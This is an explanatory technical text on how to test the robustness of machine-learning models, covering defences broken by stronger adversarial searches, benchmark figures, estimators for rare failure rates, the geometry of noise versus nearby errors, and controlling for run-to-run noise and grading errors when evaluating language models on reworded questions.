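A developer who keeps whatever raises accuracy under a particular search may end up with a model that merely defeats that search. Uesato and colleagues suspected that this had happened with several published defences, meaning methods for making models withstand altered inputs. They reproduced each one's accuracy under the kind of search its designers had used, then tried a better one:

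| Defence | Images and L∞ limit | Original type of search | Better search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% |
| Removing the changes with a denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Random padding and resizing | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Training on altered images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | just under 47% |

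The denoising network had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers didn't know which defence they faced. Its own designers had tested it with input changes built to fool the classifier alone. Uesato and colleagues ran an ordinary gradient search on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, which brought accuracy to zero. The generative model was harder to search because the gradient vanishes over its long cleaning calculation, so they used SPSA.

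Against a model trained on altered images, a defense usually called adversarial training, SPSA alone left 51% accuracy. It found an error that the gradient search had missed on only 0.2% of images. Agreement between two quite different methods is much better evidence than one method failing to find errors, but it doesn't prove that 47% is close to the true worst-case accuracy, since both searches could miss the same errors.

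### Checking whether a search could have found an error

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a test that checks whether the search finds a planted error. For each image, they generate random versions well inside the limit and others exactly at its edge. They replace the model's last layer with one trained to answer 0 for the inner versions and 1 for those at the edge. The original image gets a 0, so every version at the edge is now an error within the allowed limit. They then run the original search on this modified model. The search fails the test if it finds an error for fewer than 95% of images.

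The original searches for 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. One search found the planted errors only 4% of the time. Its code let some of the network's internal averages change during the search, so the model behaved differently from the one under test. Fixing this and increasing the number of search steps from 20 to 75 raised the success rate to 100%, and the defence's worst-case accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

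One of the two searches that wrongly passed the planted-error test was sound, except that it tried to move the model away from its own answer instead of away from the right answer. On images the model already got wrong, the search sometimes corrected the mistake, and the evaluation counted this as a success for the model. The planted-error test cannot detect this flaw, because the modified model is right on every original image. In the other case, random guessing found the planted errors more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to reveal much. For this reason, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend comparing each search with random guessing.

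Failing is also inconclusive. Four of the improved searches scored below 95% even though they had broken the defences they targeted. A low score is a reason not to trust a high worst-case accuracy, but it doesn't show the true figure.

### Signs of a weak search

Several cheaper checks use results that a working search could not produce. Most of these come from Carlini and colleagues:

- Accuracy stays up as the limit grows. At half the full range, where every image can become the same grey, a model can be right on at most one class. With no limit, the search can replace the image with one of another class, so accuracy should reach zero. Such changes no longer preserve the right answer, but here they test the search and not the model.
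- A larger limit gives higher accuracy than a smaller one. Every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger.
- One large step finds more errors than many small ones.
- A search without gradients, or random noise, finds errors that the gradient search missed. The gradient search has more information and should rarely do worse, so the model is probably hiding its gradient.
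- Changes built to fool a similar model succeed where a direct search fails.
- Doubling the number of steps still turns up new errors, which means that the search stopped too early.
- The tester used only the search that the developer had used in training. The model may have adapted to that search in particular.

An entry on RobustBench shows the fourth sign. The model, which replaces the usual activation function with one that jumps abruptly, had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. One restart of a gradient search and 30 restarts of Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients, reduced its accuracy to 7.40%.

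Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence can pass every check on their list, and they also advise testers to adapt the search to the particular model. Uesato and colleagues examined a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught 99.7% of altered images when the search did not account for the detector, but none when the search was also designed to evade it.

### Current figures for image classifiers

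*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool and RobustBench as the reference benchmark, as of September 2026. The leaderboard excludes models that give zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop for each answer, since these features often only make searching harder. It also lowers an entry's figure when someone finds more errors with a better search. These were the top entries for each type of image and limit, from the RobustBench page of April 2026 for the first row and the copy by Ecosyste.ms for the others:

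| Images and limit | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy (upper bound) | Gap (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 10.57 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.56 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 18.94 points |

Ordinary models have a worst-case accuracy of 0% under both CIFAR-10 limits and the ImageNet limit, so their gap equals their clean accuracy, which is 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and 76.52% on ImageNet.

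The top model in the first row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, and better ones may exist elsewhere. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with an L∞ limit, for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. If the limit is also 4/255, that is 11 points above the leaderboard's best.

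Further testing can lower even these figures. The model now in second place on CIFAR-10 scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but a tailored search lowered its score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still quotes the higher figure and calls the model the most robust. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers tried input changes built for the model it was based on. For most entries with a second evaluation, though, the difference is a few hundredths of a percentage point.

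The gap also doesn't show how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 41 of the CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of identical architecture and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower on average. Lower clean accuracy makes the gap smaller without making the model better under attack.

A model that scores well under one limit may also do poorly on other kinds of change. In another demonstration from RobustBench's documentation, an ordinary model correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images, while three models trained to withstand L∞ changes correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for these models. According to the documentation, such training helps on average across common kinds of image damage.

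## Sampling random changes, and what sampling misses

To estimate how often random changes cause errors, a tester draws changes from a stated distribution, runs the model on each changed input and counts the errors. This works well for common failures, but rare ones take a huge number of draws to find. The tester also learns little from a long run without failures about how close the nearest error is to the original input.

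### Estimating a failure rate

Suppose a tester adds random noise to one image N times and the model errs on k of the noisy copies. The estimated failure rate is k/N, and 1 − k/N estimates the image's probabilistic robustness. If the true failure rate is p, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N). For small p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(pN), so getting it down to 10% requires pN = 100, or about 100 observed failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule for engineering models, where estimating a failure rate of 10^(−r) takes about 10^(r+2) samples. That is 100,000 runs for a rate of one in a thousand and 100 billion for one in a billion.

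If the tester sees no failures, the estimate is zero, but the true rate may not be. The probability of N draws without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

For 2,000 draws the bound is 0.15%, so the model may still fail on one noisy copy in about 670. A single failure among the 2,000 would raise the bound to 0.24%. Each bound covers only one image. A tester who checks 1,000 images and wants all 1,000 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence needs a bound of about 0.50% for each.

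Small samples also add error to the thresholded measures. Robey and colleagues drew 100 changes per image, so at a tolerance of 1% an image passes with at most one failure. An image with a true failure rate of 2% should not pass but does 40% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.5% should pass but doesn't 9% of the time.

Average perturbed accuracy is much easier to estimate. If a tester draws one random change for each of 10,000 images and the model gets 95% of them right, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 0.4 points, the same as for ordinary test accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that one change per item is often accurate enough, because a few fragile items dominate the average and the errors for individual items tend to cancel. Testing more changes per item reduces only the variance within items. In the earlier example of 100 questions, wording accounted for 27% of the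 variance, so even unlimited rewordings would shrink the standard error by only 14%, and adding new questions would help more. However, testing one change per item cannot identify which items are fragile.

### Estimators for rarer failures

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method called multi-level splitting, which replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. Let s be the best competing class's score minus the score of the model's original answer, so that the answer changes when s reaches zero. The procedure is:

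1. Draw 10,000 random changes and calculate s for each.
2. Keep the 1,000 changes with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first level, L₁, which about 10% of random changes reach.
3. Copy the kept changes at random until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy around in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below L₁. The result is roughly a random sample of the changes that score at least L₁.
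4. Repeat from this sample with a higher level each time, until the level reaches zero.

The failure rate is the product of the shares kept. With K levels, the last of them zero, and L₀ = −∞,

$$P(s\ge 0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

If six rounds each keep 10% of the copies, and 30% of the final sample are failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or three in ten million. With 1,000 steps per copy, as in Webb and colleagues' first test, each round takes 10 million runs of the model. If failures are ten times rarer, splitting needs one more round, while plain sampling needs ten times as many draws. For a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰, splitting needs about 100 million runs and plain sampling about a trillion.

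That first test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. An exact verifier had already checked 500 properties of this network and found that 172 could fail. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed eight of the 172, while splitting found failures for all of them. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where its results matched those of plain sampling.

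The estimate can still be biased if the copies don't move far enough in step 3, because they remain too similar to one another. If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero, so the tester has to stop at some minimum probability and report a failure probability of zero. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might still find an error in a region with a probability below that minimum. They recommend their measure for changes that occur by chance.

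Zhao lists 15 papers since 2019 on estimating probabilistic robustness and related quantities. Some refine splitting, and a 2023 method uses the model's gradient to move the samples more efficiently. Others derive limits on the failure rate from the network's layers. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the space of inputs into safe and unsafe regions and calculates a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. *BaB-prob* (2025) also verifies such probabilities but calculates some of them by sampling, so its certificates hold with a stated confidence, nearly always above 99.99%.

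In importance sampling, the tester instead draws changes from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure by its probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the sampling distribution. This requires knowing where the most likely failures are. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) tried it on a digit classifier with only 20 neurons in each of two layers. Even in a network that small, failures concentrated around a huge number of separate points.

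The same problem arises with language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small models produce a particular token across a whole distribution of inputs, rather than across changes to one question. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and both did better than plain sampling. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and found that importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimate was exactly zero.

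Parulekar and Liu therefore applied splitting to the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, which unlike words can change in small steps. Their method needs a fitted distribution of normal activations, and a poor fit biases the estimate. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method beat the strongest competing method on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. The competing method tended to overestimate and could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, so a tester who mainly fears missing a failure might prefer it.

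### What failures in noise say about nearby errors

For a simple kind of model, the failure rate in noise gives the exact distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues consider a classifier with a flat boundary, so that its error set is a half-space, everything on the far side of the boundary. Gaussian noise of scale σ adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. If the boundary is a distance d away, the error rate is

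$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\qquad\text{and so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Suppose the error rate is 1% and σ is 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is σ√n = 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error. If each input had only three values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. The ratio grows with the number of dimensions because more dimensions make typical noise longer without changing the distance to the boundary.

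The formula still holds fairly well for real networks, even though their boundaries are curved. To check it, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate on each test image and searched for the nearest error. The formula was least accurate for a model trained against attacks, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

The formula can also miss much closer errors. For the panda photograph, it predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, while a search found one somewhat closer, at 0.189. A search for any wrong class found an error at only 0.024, where the model classifies the image as "indri", a kind of lemur. An error region this close to the image can still be too small for random noise to hit often.

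The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does not assume a flat boundary, but it applies to noisy copies of an image rather than the original. If a noisy copy lands in the error set with probability μ, below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the error set is a half-space. For any model with 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

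The original image may be much farther from an error than its noisy copies are. For example, a model might err only on inputs more than 5.71 from the original, which includes about 1% of noisy copies. A typical copy, at 5.54, is then only about 0.17 from an error, while the original is 5.71 from one. So if a model fails on some noisy copies, typical copies must have errors close by, but how close the original is to an error depends on the shape of the boundary.

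The inequality also sets a maximum error rate in noise for any given median distance. At σ = 0.1, a median distance of 0.5 requires an error rate below about three in ten million, and a distance of 1 requires a rate below about 10⁻²³. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance for five models and found it already close to the largest value that the models' error rates in noise allow. Increasing the distance substantially would therefore require fewer errors in noise.

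Diochnos and colleagues proved a similar bound for strings of n bits, all equally likely. The randomness here is in the data rather than in noise around one input. For any classifier that is wrong on 1% of strings, when n is large, an adversary who may change about 1.17√n bits can raise the error rate to 50%, and changing about 2.34√n bits raises it to 99%. For 10,000-bit strings, that is about 117 and 234 bits.

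The constant comes from the same normal curve. The number of 1s in a random string has a standard deviation of √n/2. The hardest error sets to reach consist of all strings with unusually many 1s, or are equivalent to such a set. The 1% of strings with the most 1s starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, a distance of 2.33 × √n/2, or about 1.16√n. Changing up to that many bits is enough to bring half of all strings into the error set.

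Two conditions limit the result. It uses the error-region definition, so it also counts bit changes that alter the right answer. It assumes all strings are equally likely, which is not true of images or text. Diochnos and colleagues present such bounds as first steps towards understanding realistic data.

### Why random changes rarely find nearby errors

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, start from the opposite observation, that large random changes hardly ever trigger errors that a small deliberate change can reach. They explain it with two balls of radius 1 in n dimensions, whose centres are 2ε apart. Each ball contains the inputs of one class, and the classifier divides the classes with the plane halfway between the centres. If inputs are uniformly distributed within each ball, three bounds hold:

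$$\Pr[\text{right on an unchanged input}]\ \ge\ 1-\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon^2)^{n/2}$$

$$\Pr[\text{some change of size}\le\delta\text{ causes an error}]\ \ge\ 1-\tfrac12\big(1-(\delta-\varepsilon)^2\big)^{n/2}$$

$$\Pr[\text{a random change of size}\le\delta\text{ causes an error}]\ \le\ \Big(1-\big(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{1+\delta}\big)^2\Big)^{n/2}$$

With 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.05, the centres are only 0.1 apart, yet accuracy is at least 99.9998%. At least 99.9998% of inputs are also within 0.1 of an error. But a random change of size up to 0.5 causes an error at most 0.4% of the time, and a direct calculation gives an actual rate of about four in a million.

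All three results follow from where the inputs lie. In a ball with 10,000 dimensions, a random point's position along any one direction varies by only about 0.01. The boundary is 0.05 from each centre, about five times this spread, so very few inputs cross it. A change aimed at the boundary easily reaches it, because 0.05 is a short distance. But a random change of size 0.5 spreads over 10,000 directions, so it moves the input only about 0.005 towards the boundary.

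The team tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes. For each correctly classified image, they looked for the smallest change along the gradient that caused an error. If they found one, they applied 2,000 random changes drawn from a ball up to ten times that size. The journal version, *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2024), adds other image collections. The last three columns show the share of attackable test images that failed under at least one of the 2,000 changes:

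| Images | Attackable | Random, 2 times the size | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

The first three rows are medians over several two-class problems. An image counted towards the 40.57% if even one of 2,000 random changes caused an error, so the figure is not the share of random changes that caused errors. For two example images that failed at ten times the size, only 4.15% and 0.2% of the random changes caused an error. Noise of that size also makes objects hard to recognise, so not every failure is a clear error. ImageNet pictures have about 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, which fits the low figure in the last row.

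The networks failed more often than the simplest version of the theory allows. The journal version proves that if an input is at distance ε from a flat boundary, a random change from a ball of radius δ crosses the boundary with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2). With 3,072 dimensions and δ = 10ε, that is about one in ten million, so 2,000 changes would almost never include a failure. The most likely reason is that the attack tried only one direction per image and so overestimated the distance to the nearest error. If a flat boundary were at 60% of the measured distance, about one random change in 2,000 would cross it. Curved boundaries may also contribute.

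The results of Ford and colleagues and of Sutton and colleagues may seem to conflict, but they fit together. For a flat boundary, the half-space formula gives:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise is farther by, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ | 24 times | 167 times |
| 0.15% | 2.97σ | 19 times | 131 times |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 12 times | 82 times |
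| One in a billion | 6.00σ | 9 times | 65 times |

A tester who sees failures in 1% of noisy copies can infer that an error is close. If only one copy in a billion fails, the nearest error on CIFAR-10 is still nine times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy, but 2,000 draws would almost certainly miss it. If 2,000 draws produce no failures, a flat boundary must be at least about 3σ away, with 95% confidence. A billion draws without failures would raise that minimum only to 5.8σ, about a tenth of the distance to typical noise. If the boundary is not flat, sampling gives no such minimum, because a small error region can lie right next to the image.

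The journal version describes a theoretical exception, replacing the full balls with two half-balls whose flat faces meet at the boundary. Many inputs then lie so close to the boundary that random changes keep causing errors as the number of dimensions grows. If a fixed gap separates the half-balls, such errors become exponentially rare. A margin between the classes, which a developer would normally want, therefore makes random testing miss the nearby errors.

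Random noise can still support a guarantee if the developer changes the model. In randomised smoothing, which Zhao distinguishes from measuring probabilistic robustness, the system classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins with probability p above one half, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can overturn it. With p = 99% and σ = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is again 0.23. Sutton and colleagues object that methods based on noise need exponentially many samples to find even one failure in high dimensions. They are right about using noise to find errors in the original model, but the smoothing guarantee doesn't depend on finding any. However, the guarantee covers only the smoothed model, every answer takes many runs, and the guaranteed distance grows as slowly as the distances in the table.

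### Training against one kind of change and testing on another

If the nearest error moves farther away, random changes should cause fewer errors too. For a flat boundary, doubling the distance from 2.33σ to 4.65σ cuts the error rate in noise from 1% to about two in a million. But even a thousandfold cut in that error rate, from 1% to 0.001%, less than doubles the distance. Training against attacks should therefore help with noise more than training on noise helps against attacks.

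*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on seven image datasets and found this pattern in most cases. The table shows results for one architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by a uniformly random amount of up to 0.03 or 0.12. PRBench measures random-change accuracy only on images that the model classified correctly before the change. The last two columns therefore multiply it by clean accuracy to give the share of all images that the model classifies correctly both before and after a random change.

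| Training | Clean accuracy | Still right, 0.03 | Still right, 0.12 | Right before and after, 0.03 | Right before and after, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| On Gaussian noise | 93.32% | 99.41% | 85.32% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| Against a gradient attack | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
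| Against attacks, aimed at random changes | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training against attacks improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that separate training methods for random changes may have limited practical use. The "still right" columns support the first claim, but training against the gradient attack lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. Under faint noise, the share of all images classified correctly both before and after the change is about 9 points higher for the ordinary model than for the attack-trained model. Under the strongest uniform noise, the attack-trained model does far better than the ordinary one, but only about as well as the model trained on Gaussian noise.

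These results seem to disagree with those of Robey and colleagues, whose ordinary model had higher average accuracy under random changes than their attack-trained one, because the two studies count different images. Zhang and colleagues criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including images that the model got wrong before any change, and they excluded such images from their own figures. Excluding them isolates the effect of the changes, while including them gives a better estimate of how many answers will be right in use. Including them does not count a repeated mistake as correct, as long as the tester marks against the right answers.

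Training on random changes gave almost no protection against attacks. The ordinary model and the one trained on uniform noise both had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.34% for the model trained against a gradient attack. A model trained with CVaR, which emphasises the worst random changes, had 33.45% accuracy under one gradient search but 0% under another, so the higher figure reflects a weak search. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise moved the nearest errors farther away, but those errors can still be within an attacker's limit, which would explain why Sutton and colleagues saw little change in the share of attackable images.

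Measured robustness also depends on the noise distribution. At the same nominal radius of 0.1, the ordinary model stayed correct on 61.65% of the images it had originally classified correctly under uniform noise, but only 44.2% under Gaussian noise. The attack-trained model changed much less, from 96.59% to 94.5%. A tester who doesn't know which noise to expect should therefore report results for several distributions. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses the same problem with a conservative estimator for unknown distributions.

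## Ruling out noise, grading errors and memorised test questions

A language model's score can fall on reworded questions even if the rewording doesn't affect the model. The model may answer differently from one run to the next, or the grading program may fail to recognise a right answer in an unexpected format. Memorised test questions are only one possible cause of a real drop.

### Repeating the original question

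Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on every run and whatever the wording. If a tester asks each question in 20 wordings, the model gets all 20 right on only about 36% of questions (0.95²⁰), so worst-case accuracy seems to be 59 points below clean accuracy. Asking the original question 20 times would also give about 36%, and average accuracy would be 95% in both tests.

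To control for noise, a tester should also ask the original question as many times as there are wordings, with the same settings, and calculate every measure on both sets of answers. For an original and 19 rewordings, that means asking the original 20 times. If worst-case accuracy is 30% over the wordings and 36% over the repeats, only the 6-point difference is evidence of sensitivity to wording.

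Noise of this size occurs in practice. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five language models ten times on eight tasks with unchanged prompts and at temperature 0, a setting that many users expect to give the same answer every time. GPT-4o's median accuracy on 100 college mathematics questions was 69%, but it got only 44% right in all ten runs and 88% right in at least one. On a simple logic task, it got 99.6% right in all ten runs. Some of the variation may come from grading, because the program that extracted the answers relied partly on hard-coded rules.

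### Why temperature 0 does not always remove the noise

A language model writes one token at a time. If y_i is its score for token i, a temperature of T gives that token the probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature T shifts probability towards the highest-scoring token. At T = 0, the software always picks that token instead of drawing one at random, which is called greedy decoding.

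The model's token scores can still vary slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Servers process requests in batches, and the order of the additions depends on the shape of the batch, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can swap their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards may change. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote the same text whether it processed a prompt alone, in a batch of 32 or 128 copies, or among 128 mixed prompts, but in a batch of eight copies the text diverged at token 58.

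Such differences in text are common. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched six small models between two 16-bit number formats and found that 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text. Many of those texts may still contain the same final answer, so the effect on accuracy can be much smaller, but it isn't always small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With one of the 16-bit formats, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 points. With 32-bit numbers, it barely varied. Reasoning models are especially affected because they write long answers and their two most likely next tokens often have similar probabilities.

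A tester who runs a model on their own machines can often remove this noise. Atil and colleagues got repeatable results from Llama-3-8B by running it locally without the usual speed optimisations. Users of commercial models have less control. Google describes its models' output at temperature 0 as "mostly" deterministic, according to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), and *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models do not accept the setting. GPT-5, which is one of them, had a success rate close to 96% in each of three runs on the same task in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). It wrote the same number of valid test cases in all three runs for only 33 of the 43 requirements, so a stable average can hide changes on individual items.

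*Same Question, Different Answers* relies on deterministic decoding to exclude sampling noise. This removes most of the noise, but without repeated runs we can't tell how much of the remaining variation comes from wording.

### What the control has found

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models yes-or-no puzzles about the order of people in a line. They reworded each one by replacing statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffling the statements. They also sent each original a second time, unchanged, with the same settings:

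| Model | Same answer when repeated | Same answer when reworded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 8.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 85.7% | 7.9 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6% | 72.5% | 11.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.0% | 72.1% | 5.9 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.1% | 67.1% | 8.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.8% | 57.3% | 7.5 points |

GPT-5-mini changes its answer on 33% of puzzles when they are reworded, and on 25% in the control, where the wording stays the same. Without the control, the whole 33% would seem to come from the rewording. For GPT-4.1 the figures are 12% and 4%, so rewording seems to account for a much larger share of its changes.

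Subtracting one agreement rate from the other has a drawback. Suppose a model is right with probability a on an original question and b on its rewording, and count two answers as agreeing if both are right or both are wrong. Two runs of the original agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², two runs of the rewording with probability b² + (1 − b)², and one run of each with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from the last figure gives

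$$\text{change in agreement}=-(a-b)^2$$

If rewording lowers the chance of a right answer from 90% to 80% on every question, accuracy falls by 10 points but agreement by only 1 point. If rewording instead turns 10% of questions from always right to always wrong, both fall by 10 points. A small loss spread over many questions can barely change agreement rates, so testers should report accuracy as well.

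In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) derive a general version of this formula and show how noise can hide sensitivity. They had 25 language models judge texts, giving each item with two differently worded instructions and sending each version twice. After they subtracted the repeat noise, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 3.4 points when the models chose the more relevant of two passages, and by 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5.

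One DeepSeek model gave the same coherence rating 62.8% of the time when the wording changed and 63.0% of the time when the same prompt was repeated. The model was already so inconsistent on repeats that the small difference doesn't show it is stable under rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for which repeat agreement is below 90%. When they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through software for AI agents instead of calling it directly, its repeat agreement on the coherence task fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points.

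High temperatures cause the same problem for measures based on text. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, divided the number of distinct outputs by the number of runs. For GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, this fraction was 0.24 for identical prompts and 0.57 for reworded ones. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.99 and 1.00. Almost every output was distinct even with identical prompts, so the measure could no longer detect an effect of wording.

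Repeating the original question shows whether a change to it matters at all. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the change with an ordinary paraphrase that alters a similar share of the tokens, to find out whether it matters more than other edits. A study of typos, for example, could use this comparison to separate the effect of misspelling words from that of altering so many of them.

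Repeated runs, like extra rewordings, do little to make the accuracy estimate itself more precise. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analyses 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. For the median model, extra runs could narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of problems. Treating a model's 495 answers as independent makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems.

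### Grading errors

Automatic grading can also make a stable model look unstable. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options and takes the highest as its answer, without using any text the model writes. Another common method searches the model's text for a fixed pattern, such as "The answer is B". Both can fail if a new prompt leads the model to write "(2)" or to begin with an explanation.

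Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates that changed the instructions and answer format but not the questions. The researchers graded the answers with the usual automatic rules where these existed, and again with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with that standard deviation cannot span more than about 2.5 points, so the true figure is probably 1.7.

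The models' rankings also became more stable. The middle columns of the table below give the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template ranks the models in the same order. The last column comes from human graders, who checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark in all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, automatic rules | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same result in all 12 templates |
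|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | no rules available | 0.81 | 88% |

The first three rows compare the same four open-weight models under both methods. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for GPQA Diamond with the judge, but that figure includes three commercial models that the automatic rules could not score. On MATH, where the rules check whether two expressions are mathematically equal, they did as well as the judge, so the problem is crude rules rather than automatic grading in general.

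These results are strong evidence that bad grading caused much of the reported variation in average scores, but weaker evidence that individual answers are stable. Across all six benchmarks, human graders found the same result with all 12 templates on 73% of questions. On the other 27%, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On MATH, the average hardly moved, yet the result changed on 32% of questions. Hua and colleagues describe this variation as minimal, which is fair for comparing models but not for a user who needs the right answer every time. Some of the 27% may be run-to-run noise, since the study relied on greedy decoding and reports no repeated runs.

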